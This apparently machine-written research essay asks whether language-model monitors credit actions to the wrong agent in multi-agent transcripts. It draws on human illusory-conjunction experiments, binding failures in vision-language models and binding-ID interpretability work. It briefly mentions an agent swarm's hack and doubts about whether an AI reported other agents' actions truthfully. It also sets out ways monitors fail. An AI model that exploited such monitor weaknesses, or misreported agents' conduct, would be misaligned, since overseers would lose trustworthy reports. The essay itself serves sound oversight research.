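# Do language models confuse who did what when they monitor multi-agent transcripts?

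## What misattribution is and how a monitor can commit it

Misattribution is reporting an action that really happened but naming the wrong party as the one who took it. An agent is a language model that can use software tools to open files, run programs or send messages. A *monitor* is a language model that reads a record of agents' behaviour and reports or scores what it finds. When several agents worked together, a monitor can describe every action in the record correctly but attribute one to the wrong agent, and so accuse an innocent agent or clear the responsible one.

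### The record and its reader

A transcript is the record of an agent's work. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that a transcript usually contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tool outputs. A *multi-agent transcript* holds the messages, tool calls and tool outputs of several agents in one log. An *entity* is anything in the transcript that can speak or act, whether an agent, a tool or a user. A *property* is anything true of an entity in the transcript, such as an action, a statement, a permission or a role.

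The plainest layout is a numbered list in which each line gives an agent's name and then its contribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the log in this way to the model that must judge it. *RecordRoute* (2026), on diagnosing failed runs, puts the same thing formally. A run is an ordered sequence of records

sᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ, zᵢ),

where cᵢ is the step or round, aᵢ identifies the actor, xᵢ holds the messages, reasoning or tool use, and zᵢ holds structural details such as the type of record. Several records can share one cᵢ, because several actors can act in the same round. Knowing when something happened is then not enough to know who did it.

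Agents often share a record because they work together. *GroupChat*, a documentation page for the multi-agent framework AG2, describes a single conversation thread. A manager picks the next speaker, that agent speaks, and the manager broadcasts the message to all the others. A chat cannot start if two agents have the same name. In the sample session, a teacher, a planner and a reviewer prepare a lesson on the solar system. All three run on the same model and differ in their names and instructions. The reviewer suggests a "planet facts" game, and the planner's next message adds the game to the revised plan and describes it at greater length. Anyone who later wants to know whose idea the game was will find it under both names, with the fuller description under the planner's, even though the reviewer suggested it.

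In other systems, an agent delegates work to other agents. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's logging tool, describes one turn in which a main agent started two subagents. The subagents ran for 24 and 21 seconds, their runs overlapped, and the three agents made ten tool calls in total. OpenAI's dashboard files each step under the agent that performed it, so the structure of the record shows who did what.

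A monitor may receive a less structured transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a tool for running a language model over large numbers of transcripts, has a helper function that turns the messages into one numbered text. By default, the function drops the system messages, where developers usually put an agent's standing instructions. For sessions with subagents, Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* guide describes a different arrangement, in which the model scans each agent's conversation separately. This removes many of the chances to mix up two agents, but not all of them, because subagents feed their findings back into the main agent's thread. A model that reads one conversation at a time also has less information about how two agents' actions fit together.

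Models read these transcripts because people cannot keep up with them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI help. By Hall and Thompson's account, the team finished with doubts about whether the AI had been truthful about what the other agents did.

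The monitor's task can be as short as a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent exhibit any harmful behavior?", one of Meridian Labs' samples. That question leaves much more room for confusion when there are six agents than when there is one. Longer instructions explicitly ask the monitor to sort actions by agent. The prompt in *ASCon* (2026), a work on finding faulty agents, has the model list each agent and summarise what it did, compare those actions with a set of error definitions, and then name the faulty agents with an error code for each. If the summary puts one agent's action under another's name, the later steps judge the wrong agent, even if their reasoning is sound. The prompt also requires names that match the log exactly, which catches misspelled names but not actions credited to the wrong agent under a correctly spelled name.

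### A six-line example

Consider an invented log with three agents: a Planner that hands out work, a Coder and a Reviewer.

| Line | Entity | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Assigns the October payroll total to the Coder, with approval to read the payroll file; assigns a software vendor's question to the Reviewer |
| 2 | Coder | Opens the October payroll file |
| 3 | File tool | Returns 212 rows, to the Coder only |
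| 4 | Reviewer | Reads the vendor's message, which asks which version of a program the team uses |
| 5 | Reviewer | Emails the version number to the vendor's outside address |
| 6 | Coder | Gives the payroll total to the Planner |

Nothing here is improper. A monitor reads the log and reports that the Coder emailed the payroll file to an outside address.

Reports on this log can go wrong in four ways, which are easy to run together.

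| Error | A report that commits it | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A list of outside contacts that comes back empty | The email on line 5 |
| Fabrication | The Planner deleted the payroll file | No deletion by any entity |
| Misattribution | The Coder emailed an outside address | That email, sent by the Reviewer |
| Wrong blame | The Coder is at fault for totalling the wrong month | The Coder opened the file for the month that the Planner chose |

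The log and the monitor's report can each be represented as a set of pairs (e, p), where e is an entity and p is a property. Call the log's set L. A reported pair (e, p) is correct if it is in L. It is a misattribution if L pairs p with another entity but not with e, and a fabrication if L doesn't pair p with any entity. An omission is a pair in L that is needed to answer the monitor's question but whose property appears nowhere in the report. These definitions don't cover wrong blame, because a monitor can report only correct pairs and still pick the wrong cause.

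In the payroll report, the claim that the Coder "emailed the payroll file to an outside address" combines two acts from the log. The Coder handled the payroll file, and the Reviewer emailed an outside address. No entity did both, so a strict marker would call the claim a fabrication, but the monitor invented neither act. It attributed the Reviewer's email to the Coder, and the leak then seemed to follow. Psychologists call the equivalent mistake in vision an *illusory conjunction*, in which features of two different objects combine into one that was never there. To catch such errors, it is sensible to split a report into the smallest claims that a line of the log could confirm and check the entity for each.

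Wrong blame is a different error because it concerns causes. Suppose the company had wanted the November total and the Planner asked for October by mistake. A monitor might correctly report that the Coder opened the October file, then fault the Coder for the wrong total. It would have matched every action to the right agent but blamed the wrong one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the immediate executor of an action and the chain of responsibility behind it, which can run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service. A monitor can usually identify the executor from a line of the log, but to trace the chain it must judge who asked for what and what would have happened otherwise. Benchmarks such as that of Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), which link each failure to an agent and a decisive step, test both abilities.

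*VerifyMAS* (2026), which also traces failures, gives its judging model instructions that bear on both problems. The model must not blame an agent merely because the agent's name appears near the error, which is one way a monitor could attribute an action to an uninvolved agent. It also must not blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless that agent's own action contributed to the failure. Under this second rule, the model should not blame the Coder in the November case.

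A wrong name counts against the monitor only if the log contained the right one. Nian and colleagues allow policy checks to return "undecidable", as well as "comply" or "violate", when the record lacks a field that the rule depends on. Similarly, if line 5 showed an email with no sender, the right answer would be that the sender can't be determined from the log.

### What each error costs

In the example, the misattribution produces a false accusation. The company may shut down the Coder and start warning 212 employees about a leak that never occurred. If the email itself had been an offence, the same mistake would also have cleared the Reviewer, the actual offender.

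Merging two harmless acts can create a false violation, because many safety rules concern combinations of acts. A sample policy from Nian and colleagues forbids any external network call after access to a certain class of data unless the data has first been sanitised. The Coder accessed the data but made no external call, and the Reviewer sent the email without having accessed the data, so both complied. If a monitor attributes lines 2 and 5 to the same agent, that agent appears to have broken the rule, and genuine log lines in the forbidden order support the accusation.

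Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works the same way. To protect against attackers who hide instructions in the text an agent reads, it allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The Coder has the second property, and the Reviewer, which read and answered a stranger's message, has the other two. A single agent that did everything in lines 2 to 5 would have all three.

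Misattribution can also hide a real violation. If the Coder really had read the payroll file and emailed it out, a monitor that attributed the email to the Reviewer would treat one violation as two unremarkable acts by different agents. It would miss the offender even though it had noticed both the read and the email.

Fabrication also leads to false accusations, but it is probably easier to catch than misattribution. Someone who searches the log for the Planner's deletion finds nothing, whereas a search for an email to an outside address turns one up, and the reader may stop there without checking who sent it. With omission, nobody is accused and an offender keeps working. Wrong blame mostly leads to a wasted repair, as when the company rewrites the Coder's instructions and the Planner goes on choosing the wrong month. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a comparable case,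 in which operators retrain a model when they needed to quarantine its stored memory. The survey calls this misattribution, a term it applies to any failure traced to the wrong causal layer. Under the narrower definition used here, the case is wrong blame.

An overall accuracy score doesn't show these differences. Suppose two monitors each answer 180 of 200 questions correctly, scoring 90%. If one monitor's mistakes are all omissions and the other's are all misattributions, the first overlooks events while the second blames agents that weren't involved, and they would need very different fixes. AISI makes a similar complaint about pass rates for agents, which show how often agents fail but not why, and can be alike for agents with different safety properties.

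Scoring each agent separately does not identify misattribution either. Suppose the Reviewer emailed an outside address, and the test asks whether the Planner, the Coder and the Reviewer each did so. A monitor that attributes the email to the Coder answers no, yes and no, which counts as one false alarm and one miss. A monitor that overlooked the Reviewer's email and separately invented one by the Coder gives the same answers. The test can distinguish these errors only by checking how the monitor describes the email. If the monitor says the Coder's email went to the vendor and contained the version number, as the Reviewer's did, then it has attributed the Reviewer's email to the Coder.

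### Binding and load

*Binding* is the link between a property and the entity it belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, give the example of a text that mentions a green square and a blue circle. A model that retained the colours and shapes but not their pairing could not say what colour the square was. The problem is older than language models, and *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes it as a fundamental problem studied in psychology.

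*Load* is anything that makes a question harder to answer without changing the answer, such as more entities, more similar entities, a mixed order of events, or a second task for the monitor to do at the same time. For example, the payroll log could have four more Coders, each opening its own file, with their lines scattered among the Reviewer's. The Reviewer would still have sent the email, but the monitor would have to keep many more links apart to identify the sender.

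## Illusory conjunctions in people and in vision-language models

People also lose track of which property belongs to which object. Psychologists have measured these errors since the early 1980s. Their experiments distinguish assigning a property to the wrong object from reporting a property that no object had, and any test of a monitor must do the same.

### The flashed letters

*Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) opens with the example of a red rose, its green leaves and a grey vase. People seldom notice themselves seeing a green rose and a red vase, and they seem to match voices to speakers just as easily. Treisman and Schmidt suspected that this matching depends on attention and would fail if viewers had too little time or too much else to do.

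In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman describes one of their experiments, in which viewers saw a few coloured letters, with a black digit on either side, for about 200 milliseconds. Viewers had to report the two digits first, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. The digit task kept them from focusing on each letter in turn. On about a third of trials, viewers gave a letter the colour of a different letter, nearly as often as they reported a correct pair.

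Guessing can also produce a wrong pair. A viewer who saw the T but missed its colour might guess "green" and happen to name the colour of the letter beside it. Treisman and Schmidt therefore counted two types of mistake. A *conjunction error* gives an item a feature that belonged to another item, and a *feature error* gives it a feature that appeared nowhere in the display. Guessing produces both, but misbinding produces only conjunction errors, so having more conjunction errors than guessing would produce is evidence of misbinding.

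Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes a version of the experiment in which viewers looked for a target, such as a red N, among three coloured letters. They again reported the digits first.

| Display | Example, when the target is a red N | Viewers who reported the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | Red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Conjunction | Green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
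| Feature | Green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

Neither of the last two displays contains a red N, and in both a viewer could mistake the green N for a red one. Only the conjunction display contains something red whose color the viewer could wrongly attach to the N, and false reports were 13 percentage points more common there.

The experimenters used five colours and five letters so that guessing would favour neither error. A viewer who misses the colour of the N has four wrong colours to choose from, two on the other letters and two absent from the display. In general, if an experiment uses k colours and a display shows n different ones, random guesses produce conjunction errors and feature errors in the ratio

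(n − 1) : (k − n).

Raw error counts mean little unless they are compared with what guessing alone would produce. With five possible colours and three on show, a wrong guess could name either of two displayed colours or either of two absent ones, so guessing would produce the two errors in a ratio of 2 : 2. With four colours and two on show, the ratio is 1 : 2, so equal numbers of the two errors would already point to misbinding.

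Viewers could also answer wrongly on the conjunction display without seeing a red N. The display contains something red and an N, so a viewer who only checks for the two features would say yes. Prinzmetal reports that Treisman and Schmidt tested this by showing five coloured letters and asking whether any two matched in both shape and colour. Viewers reported more false matches when the display offered more chances for a misbinding to create one, even after allowing for the number of features that the letters shared.

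Another of the 1982 experiments used four shapes in two rows. The shapes differed in form, size, colour and whether they were filled, and viewers had to describe the one indicated by a marker that appeared afterwards. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, write that viewers made more conjunction errors than feature errors when they had to report the digits, but not when they didn't. According to Treisman, similarity between the shapes made no difference. Viewers were as likely to transfer blue by mistake from a small outlined circle to a large triangle as from one large triangle to another.

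### Feature integration theory

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, had already proposed an explanation. The visual system first registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, and keeps each kind in its own map. One map records that there is red and another that there is a vertical line, but neither records that the vertical line is red. To pair them, a person attends to one place. Treisman describes a master map of locations that links the feature maps, so that attending to a location retrieves the features there and joins them into one object. When attention spreads over several objects, a viewer can know which features are present without knowing which ones belong together.

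This account predicts that a search for one feature should be quick however crowded the display is, while a search for a combination of features should slow down with every added item. Treisman and Gelade found both effects. According to Princeton University's *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages of the original work, each item added about 3 milliseconds to the search when the target had a unique feature. When the target was defined by colour and shape together, each item added about 29 milliseconds if the target was present and 67 if it was absent. This ratio of roughly one to two is expected if people check items one by one and stop when they find the target, on average halfway through.

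In another experiment, Treisman and Gelade flashed red O's and blue X's and asked viewers which of two targets was present, an orange letter or an H, and where it was. Treisman reports that viewers who placed the target more than one square away from its position still named it correctly about 70% of the time, where chance was 50%. When the targets were combinations of features, viewers who got the location badly wrong did no better than chance at naming it. People could therefore detect a single feature without locating it, but not a combination of features. In the payroll log, the counterpart would be a monitor that detects an email to an outside address but not which agent sent it.

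### Guessing, confusion and crowding

Other psychologists accepted that viewers made these errors but disputed the cause. Much of the case for attention rested on the finding that conjunction errors no longer outnumbered feature errors when the digit task was removed. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the two conditions had also differed in how long the display lasted, how soon viewers answered and how certain they were of the target's location. After removing these differences, they found more conjunction errors than feature errors whether or not viewers had digits to match. They attributed this surplus to the nature of the two error types rather than to a failure to integrate features, and concluded that processes after perception mattered more than perception itself.

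Henderson and McClelland tested whether viewers forgot the letters while reporting the digits. When viewers reported the letter first, the surplus vanished. This result was ambiguous, however, because viewers who know that the letter comes first may also pay less attention to the digits. In a later experiment, viewers learned which to report first only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first then reduced the surplus without eliminating it, so forgetting may explain some of the errors but can't explain all of them.

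Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, made a different objection. If a display holds a red T and a green O, a viewer asked for the colour of the T might say "green" because they joined the wrong colour to the T, or because they mistook the O for the T and correctly reported the O's colour. Donk altered the task to separate these two causes and found that the errors did not come from imperfect binding of colour to letter.

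Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, replied that such confusions do happen but leave many findings unexplained. One such finding seems to come from Prinzmetal's 1981 experiment, in which viewers searched rows of circles for a plus sign. When a display had no plus but had a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another, viewers reported a plus 18.5% of the time. When the two lines had the same orientation, and so could not form a plus, viewers reported one 6% of the time. If they were simply mistaking a single line for a plus, the two rates should have been about equal. Several viewers said, without being asked, that they had seen more than one plus or more than two lines.

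The same experiment found that features combined more readily within a perceived group. Prinzmetal held the distance between the lines constant and changed only whether they belonged to the same row of circles. Viewers reported an illusory plus on 22% of trials when the lines were in the same row and on 15% when they were in different rows.

Distance does matter in many other experiments, and Henderson and McClelland argue that most of the published errors between close neighbours reflect *crowding*, in which nearby shapes interfere with each other in peripheral vision. Such errors occur even when the display stays up for 15 seconds and viewers have nothing else to do. Errors between widely spaced items are harder to produce. Several of Henderson and McClelland's first attempts failed, and they obtained the effect reliably only after closely copying an earlier experiment. In their data, errors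 depended on whether the target letter sat just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze, and hardly at all on the other letter's position. They propose that attention to a digit casts a "shadow" over the target, into which colour from elsewhere can intrude. This substantially revises the original theory, in which features mix when they fall within the same attended area.

*Demystifying visual awareness* offers a simpler explanation, arguing that the combined task is too complex to do all at once. Treisman and Schmidt adjusted the display time to make the task neither too easy nor too hard, and at that level people will make the most obvious mistakes available, including pairing a letter with a neighbouring letter's colour. The same concern applies to tuning a test until a model starts to fail, because the tuning affects how many errors appear and perhaps which kind.

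Researchers have handled guessing better since 1982. In *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, Ashby and colleagues (1996) called the traditional way of detecting true illusory conjunctions fundamentally flawed. They replaced it with a model in which people misbind features because they are unsure where each feature was. Later researchers fit a model that estimates, for each person, how often they perceived each feature and how often they paired the features correctly.

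Ro, Pierce and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 18 people in *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*. In a task designed to produce errors, the researchers flashed a coloured triangle and a diamond of another colour for 150 milliseconds, flanked by two T's that viewers had to compare first. Viewers then picked the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. They chose correctly on 35% of trials and gave the triangle the diamond's colour on 23%. The other four wrong options drew 42%, or about 10% each. From these answers, Ro and colleagues estimated that viewers who had registered the features paired them correctly with probability 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

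In recordings of brain activity from the same trials, a signal linked to the first shift of attention towards a stimulus was weaker before other errors, but not before illusory conjunctions. A later signal linked to visual short-term memory was weaker for both. Ro and colleagues infer that binding happens after attention first reaches the display and before its contents enter short-term memory. If so, people can attend to the display and still combine its features incorrectly.

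People's confidence is also evidence against guessing as a full explanation. In one experiment in *The eye that binds*, people reported two letters and their colours, usually starting with the one on the left. They were more accurate and more confident about that letter, yet they made more conjunction errors on it. If they were guessing because they saw too little, they should have made more of these errors on the letter they were less confident about.

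On balance, the evidence for real misbinding is good, but the evidence that divided attention causes it is weaker. Donk's distinction also applies to monitors. A monitor asked what the Coder did might find the Coder's line but attach the Reviewer's email to it, or it might go to the Reviewer's line by mistake and report it accurately. Both errors produce the same false sentence. Clearer names might prevent the second error but not the first.

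### Swap errors and mistaken speakers

Experiments on memory may be a closer match to monitoring than experiments on brief glimpses, because a monitor has more than 200 milliseconds to read a log. In a typical working-memory task, people see several items, such as tilted bars in different colours. After a short delay, a cue such as a colour picks out one bar, and they reproduce its tilt. Sometimes they reproduce the tilt of a different bar. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, calls this a *swap error* and distinguishes it from ordinary imprecision, which is recalling the right bar but getting its angle slightly wrong. With eight items, swaps made up more than a third of responses. When the cue was a location, people who made a swap most often reported the item nearest to the cued one.

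*Internal but not external noise frees working memory resources* notes that swaps matter when there are many items or when locations are easy to confuse, but are extremely rare with two well-separated items. Similarly, a monitor tested on a log with two clearly different agents might make almost no misattributions, and that result might reveal little about how it would perform on a log with eight.

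*Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (McMaster, Tomić and colleagues, 2022) traced the cause of swaps by making either the cue feature or the reported feature harder to remember. Swaps increased when memory for the cue feature became less precise, and the researchers could predict their frequency from how precisely people recalled that feature when asked for it directly. On this account, a person who misremembers which bar was blue selects the wrong bar but reports its tilt faithfully. The error is in selecting the item, and the link between its features survives, much as Donk had argued for perception. The equivalent cue in a transcript is an agent's name, and similar names such as "Coder 1" and "Coder 2" would be the ones to cause swaps.

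Counting swaps requires the same care as counting conjunction errors, because a very imprecise answer about the right bar can land close to another bar's tilt by accident. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022), in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of “Swaps” in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, argue that any estimate of the swap rate depends on the model of memory used to separate swaps from imprecise answers. Reports about agents are easier to score in this respect, because agent names are distinct labels and "Coder" is not an imprecise report of "Reviewer".

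The human task that most resembles reading a multi-agent log is "who said what", in which participants follow a group discussion and later try to match each statement to its speaker. In *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*, Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978) showed slides and recordings of small groups, mixed by race or by sex, to 207 White students in three studies. Students confused speakers of the same race more often than speakers of different races. Those told that they would have to remember the speakers averaged 5.78 errors within a race and 4.29 between races, while those not told averaged 6.57 and 4.36. The instruction did little to remove the pattern, so people seem to sort speakers into categories whether or not they are trying to remember them.

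In a discussion among three women and three men, a listener who guesses at random who made a remark will more often wrongly name someone from the other group than from the speaker's own, because the other group has three wrong names and the speaker's own has two. A listener who remembers only that a woman spoke will guess the right woman a third of the time and one of the other two women the rest of the time. Many misattributions within the speaker's own group may therefore come from partial memory followed by a guess, without any false link between a statement and a person.

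Agents can also be grouped, for example by role. A log might contain three coders and three reviewers, and a monitor might retain that a coder ran a command but not which coder. If monitors behave like the students, they should confuse agents that share a role more often than agents with different roles. A table comparing the agent the monitor named with the agent that acted would show whether they do.

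### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, or produces images from text. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave such models the classic search task. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which have all since been superseded, so the percentages apply to that generation of models. In the easy condition, the model had to find a green circle among red ones. In the hard condition, it had to find a green L among red L's and green T's, so neither colour nor letter alone identified the target. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images had no target.

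All four models were perfect at the search for a single feature, however many distractors there were. On the combined search, they scored about 90% with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects rose. They made these errors even though the prompt told them to describe each shape before answering. If crowded images were the only problem, the models should have failed at both searches.

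Campbell and colleagues then asked whether the number of objects was the real source of difficulty. They proposed a different measure, the *feature triplet*, which is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that represents the features but pairs them poorly may report a yellow X, which isn't there.

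For scenes whose objects are all different and vary only in colour and shape, the number of triplets has a simple formula. Let cᵢ be the number of other objects with the same colour as object i, and sᵢ the number with the same shape. Object i is then the middle of cᵢ × sᵢ triplets, and the total is

T = Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ.

| Scene | Objects | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Green X, yellow triangle, blue circle, red square | 4 | 0 |
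| Green X, green triangle, yellow triangle, yellow circle | 4 | 2 |

In the second scene, the green triangle and the yellow triangle are each the middle of one triplet. Both scenes have the same number of objects, but according to Campbell and colleagues, the second is harder because its objects share representations of "green", "yellow" and "triangle". Those representations are active for more than one object at once, so a model must link features accurately to keep the objects apart.

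To test this, the researchers had models list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects while they varied the number of triplets. They scored each list by how many changes it would need to match the true scene. Models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets, whether the shapes were flat or three-dimensional. Image generators showed the same pattern when they drew scenes from descriptions. Errors also rose with the number of objects, so triplets add to the effect of object count. The pattern across scenes supports misbinding, but the score counts omitted objects as well as wrongly coloured ones, so the totals don't show how many mistakes were illusory conjunctions.

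The counting results also suggest interference. Models counted up to about five objects accurately, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond that. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. If variety only gave the models more to process, it should have made counting harder.

The same reasoning applies to a log if each event counts as an object whose two features are its agent and its action. Suppose the Coder reads a file, the Coder sends an email and the Reviewer sends an email. These events form a triplet because the first two share an agent and the last two share an action. The predicted error is that the Reviewer read the file. A triplet requires two agents to take the same action, so a long log in which every agent does something different would contain none. A short log in which agents share most of their actions could contain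 many. Researchers who compare monitors on logs of different lengths would need to control for how much the agents' actions overlap, or they may mistake the effect of overlap for the effect of length.

#### Why models misbind, and what helps

Campbell and colleagues trace the problem to a trade-off in how any system can represent objects. A *conjunctive* scheme has a separate representation for each combination of features, such as one for red squares and another for green circles. This prevents features from being mixed up but requires many representations. A *compositional* scheme has one representation for each feature, such as red or square, and combines them as needed. For six agents and 20 kinds of action, the conjunctive scheme would need 120 representations and the compositional scheme 26. The compositional scheme also lets a model apply what it has learned about an action to a new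 agent. However, when two agents and two actions are represented at once, the model can't tell which agent did which action unless a separate mechanism tracks the pairs.

By this argument, misbinding is a sign that models have learned reusable concepts. Campbell and colleagues therefore doubt that further training on scenes with many objects is a good fix, because it might work only by replacing those concepts with memorised combinations. This prediction is theoretical, and their evidence for shared representations comes only from behaviour because they could not examine the internals of the commercial models they tested.

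The researchers did test one remedy, which was to put fewer objects in each image. In a visual analogy task, the model saw a source pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". The researchers showed the three pairs either in one image or in three separate images. They also asked simpler questions about the relations within each pair.

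| Model | Relations, one image | Relations, separate images | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 80% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 84% | 89% | 56% | 60% |

Separate images improved every score that was below 100%. GPT-4v's accuracy at naming every feature in a problem rose from 85% to 100%. Much of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore difficulty reading a crowded scene. Gemini is the exception, because it named every feature correctly even with a single image but still solved analogies only slightly more often than chance. Its difficulty evidently lay elsewhere, and splitting the images helped it little.

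This remedy works like attention in Treisman's theory, which also isolates one object before joining its features. But here the researchers isolated the objects for the model, by cutting up images whose layout they knew. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a model could do this unaided by processing an image serially, one object at a time, or by using *slots*, separate internal stores that each hold the features of one object. As of their 2024 paper, nobody had built either into a model of that scale.

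### From pictures to transcripts

The trade-off between reusable concepts and interference also applies to text. A language model that reads "the Reviewer emailed the vendor" must combine a known role with a known action and keep that pair separate from "the Coder opened the file". The internal mechanism may differ, and researchers have studied binding in text separately. Scanning each agent's conversation on its own, as Meridian Labs' guide describes, is a remedy much like using separate images in the analogy task. A log is also easier to split than a photograph, as long as each line names its agent.

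The largest difference is that a monitor with the whole log in its input can reread the text, for example by going back to line 5 to find the word "Reviewer". Treisman and Schmidt's viewers saw the display for a fifth of a second and couldn't check it afterward, and people in the memory and "who said what" experiments answered after the material was gone. Crowding also has no direct equivalent in text, since a name doesn't blur when another name is beside it. These differences should make misattribution rarer in text than the human figures suggest. Campbell and colleagues similarly mention that language models did well on analogies written as text, while vision-language models often struggled with comparable ones in pictures.

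Access to the log helps only if the monitor consults it when answering. A monitor that summarises a long transcript in pieces and then answers from its summaries is like a person working from memory. It can't identify the sender from a summary that reads "an agent emailed the vendor", and if the summary names the wrong agent, the monitor will repeat the error and have a written source that appears to support it.

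Text is harder than vision in one respect. An object's colour and shape occupy the same place, so a map of locations can join them. An agent's actions are scattered through a log among the actions of others, so nearness is a poor guide to who did what. In the payroll log, the Reviewer's email on line 5 is directly above a line that belongs to the Coder. A monitor that relied on position would join actions by different agents, so it has to follow the names.

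## How a language model links a property to an entity in text

To follow the names in a log, a language model must link each name to what the text says about it, then find that link again when it answers a question. Researchers study this in very short texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Because the researchers made the pairs up, the model can't have learned in training that this Ann loves pie and has to get the answer from the text.

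### From "pie" to "Ann"

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. An operation called *attention* lets each token's activation take in information from earlier tokens, but not later ones.

In the example, the model first processes the two pairs. When it reaches "pie", attention can supply information about Ann, so the activation at "pie" can represent both halves of the pair. The activation at "Ann" contains nothing about pie because "pie" comes later in the text. The question then repeats "pie", which the model uses to identify the relevant pair. It carries the result to the last token of the prompt, where its answer will begin, and attention from that token retrieves "Ann" from the pair.

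Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the route in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, by asking it which box an object was in. The model normally answered 98% of these questions correctly. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the repeated object name and the token after it, accuracy fell to 8%.

The last token's activation carries a reference to the answer before it carries the answer itself. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They ran Llama 3 70B on two stories, the first with the answer "coffee" and the second with the answer "tea", and copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first. When they copied it from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activation contained the answer.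 When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story, as tea was in the second. At those layers the activation evidently meant something like "the first drink", and the model looked that up in the first story.

These stories come closer than most to the monitor's task of tracking who did what, since each one links a character, an object and a state. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. However, every story had only two characters and two objects, and they analysed only the stories for which the model answered correctly.

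### Binding IDs

A *binding ID* is an internal label that a model attaches to both an entity and its property so that it can match them later. If a text links Pete to jam and Ann to pie, Pete and jam would share one label, and Ann and pie another. The label doesn't depend on the words, so the first pair in a text gets the same label whether it is Pete and jam or Alice and France.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed this mechanism in 2023 and tested it by exchanging activations between prompts. In their main task, a model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and has to name the city one of them lives in. They ran the model on this text and saved its activations. They then ran it on a second text with different people and countries, and replaced the saved activation for one word with the corresponding one from the second run. Finally,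 they asked the question and checked which answers had changed.

They expected two results if binding IDs exist. The first, *factorizability*, means that each word's activation holds everything the model needs about that word and its label, so a researcher can replace it without disturbing the rest. Suppose the second text begins with Carol in Italy. If the activation for "Italy" replaces the one for "France" in the first text, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok, because the "Italy" activation carries the label for "first pair", which belongs to Alice in the first text. LLaMA 30B behaved this way.

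The second, *position independence*, means that the model matches labels wherever the words are in the text. Feng and Steinhardt altered the signal that encodes each word's position, gradually shifting the two names until they had swapped places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries made the model slightly favour whichever country came later, regardless of which person it was paired with.

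The researchers then changed the labels themselves. They hypothesised that a label is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model simply adds to its representation of the word. For entity e and attribute a in pair k, the activations would be

fₑ(e) + bₑ(k) and fₐ(a) + bₐ(k),

where the f terms represent the words and the b terms are the binding ID. If so, subtracting the activations of first-pair words from those of second-pair words, and averaging over many texts, should cancel out the words and leave the difference between the two labels. By adding this difference to one word and subtracting it from the other, the researchers could exchange the labels and keep the words.

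| Change | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size instead | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model misattribute the cities, giving each person the other's. When both sets were swapped, the two changes cancelled out, as expected if the model only matches labels. Random vectors had no effect, so the errors did not come from disturbing the model in general.

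A model can also confuse pairs whose labels are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the second pair's label close to the first's, accuracy in a smaller LLaMA model fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two people. This confusion might also occur when a model has many pairs to label, although the researchers set the distances artificially in this experiment.

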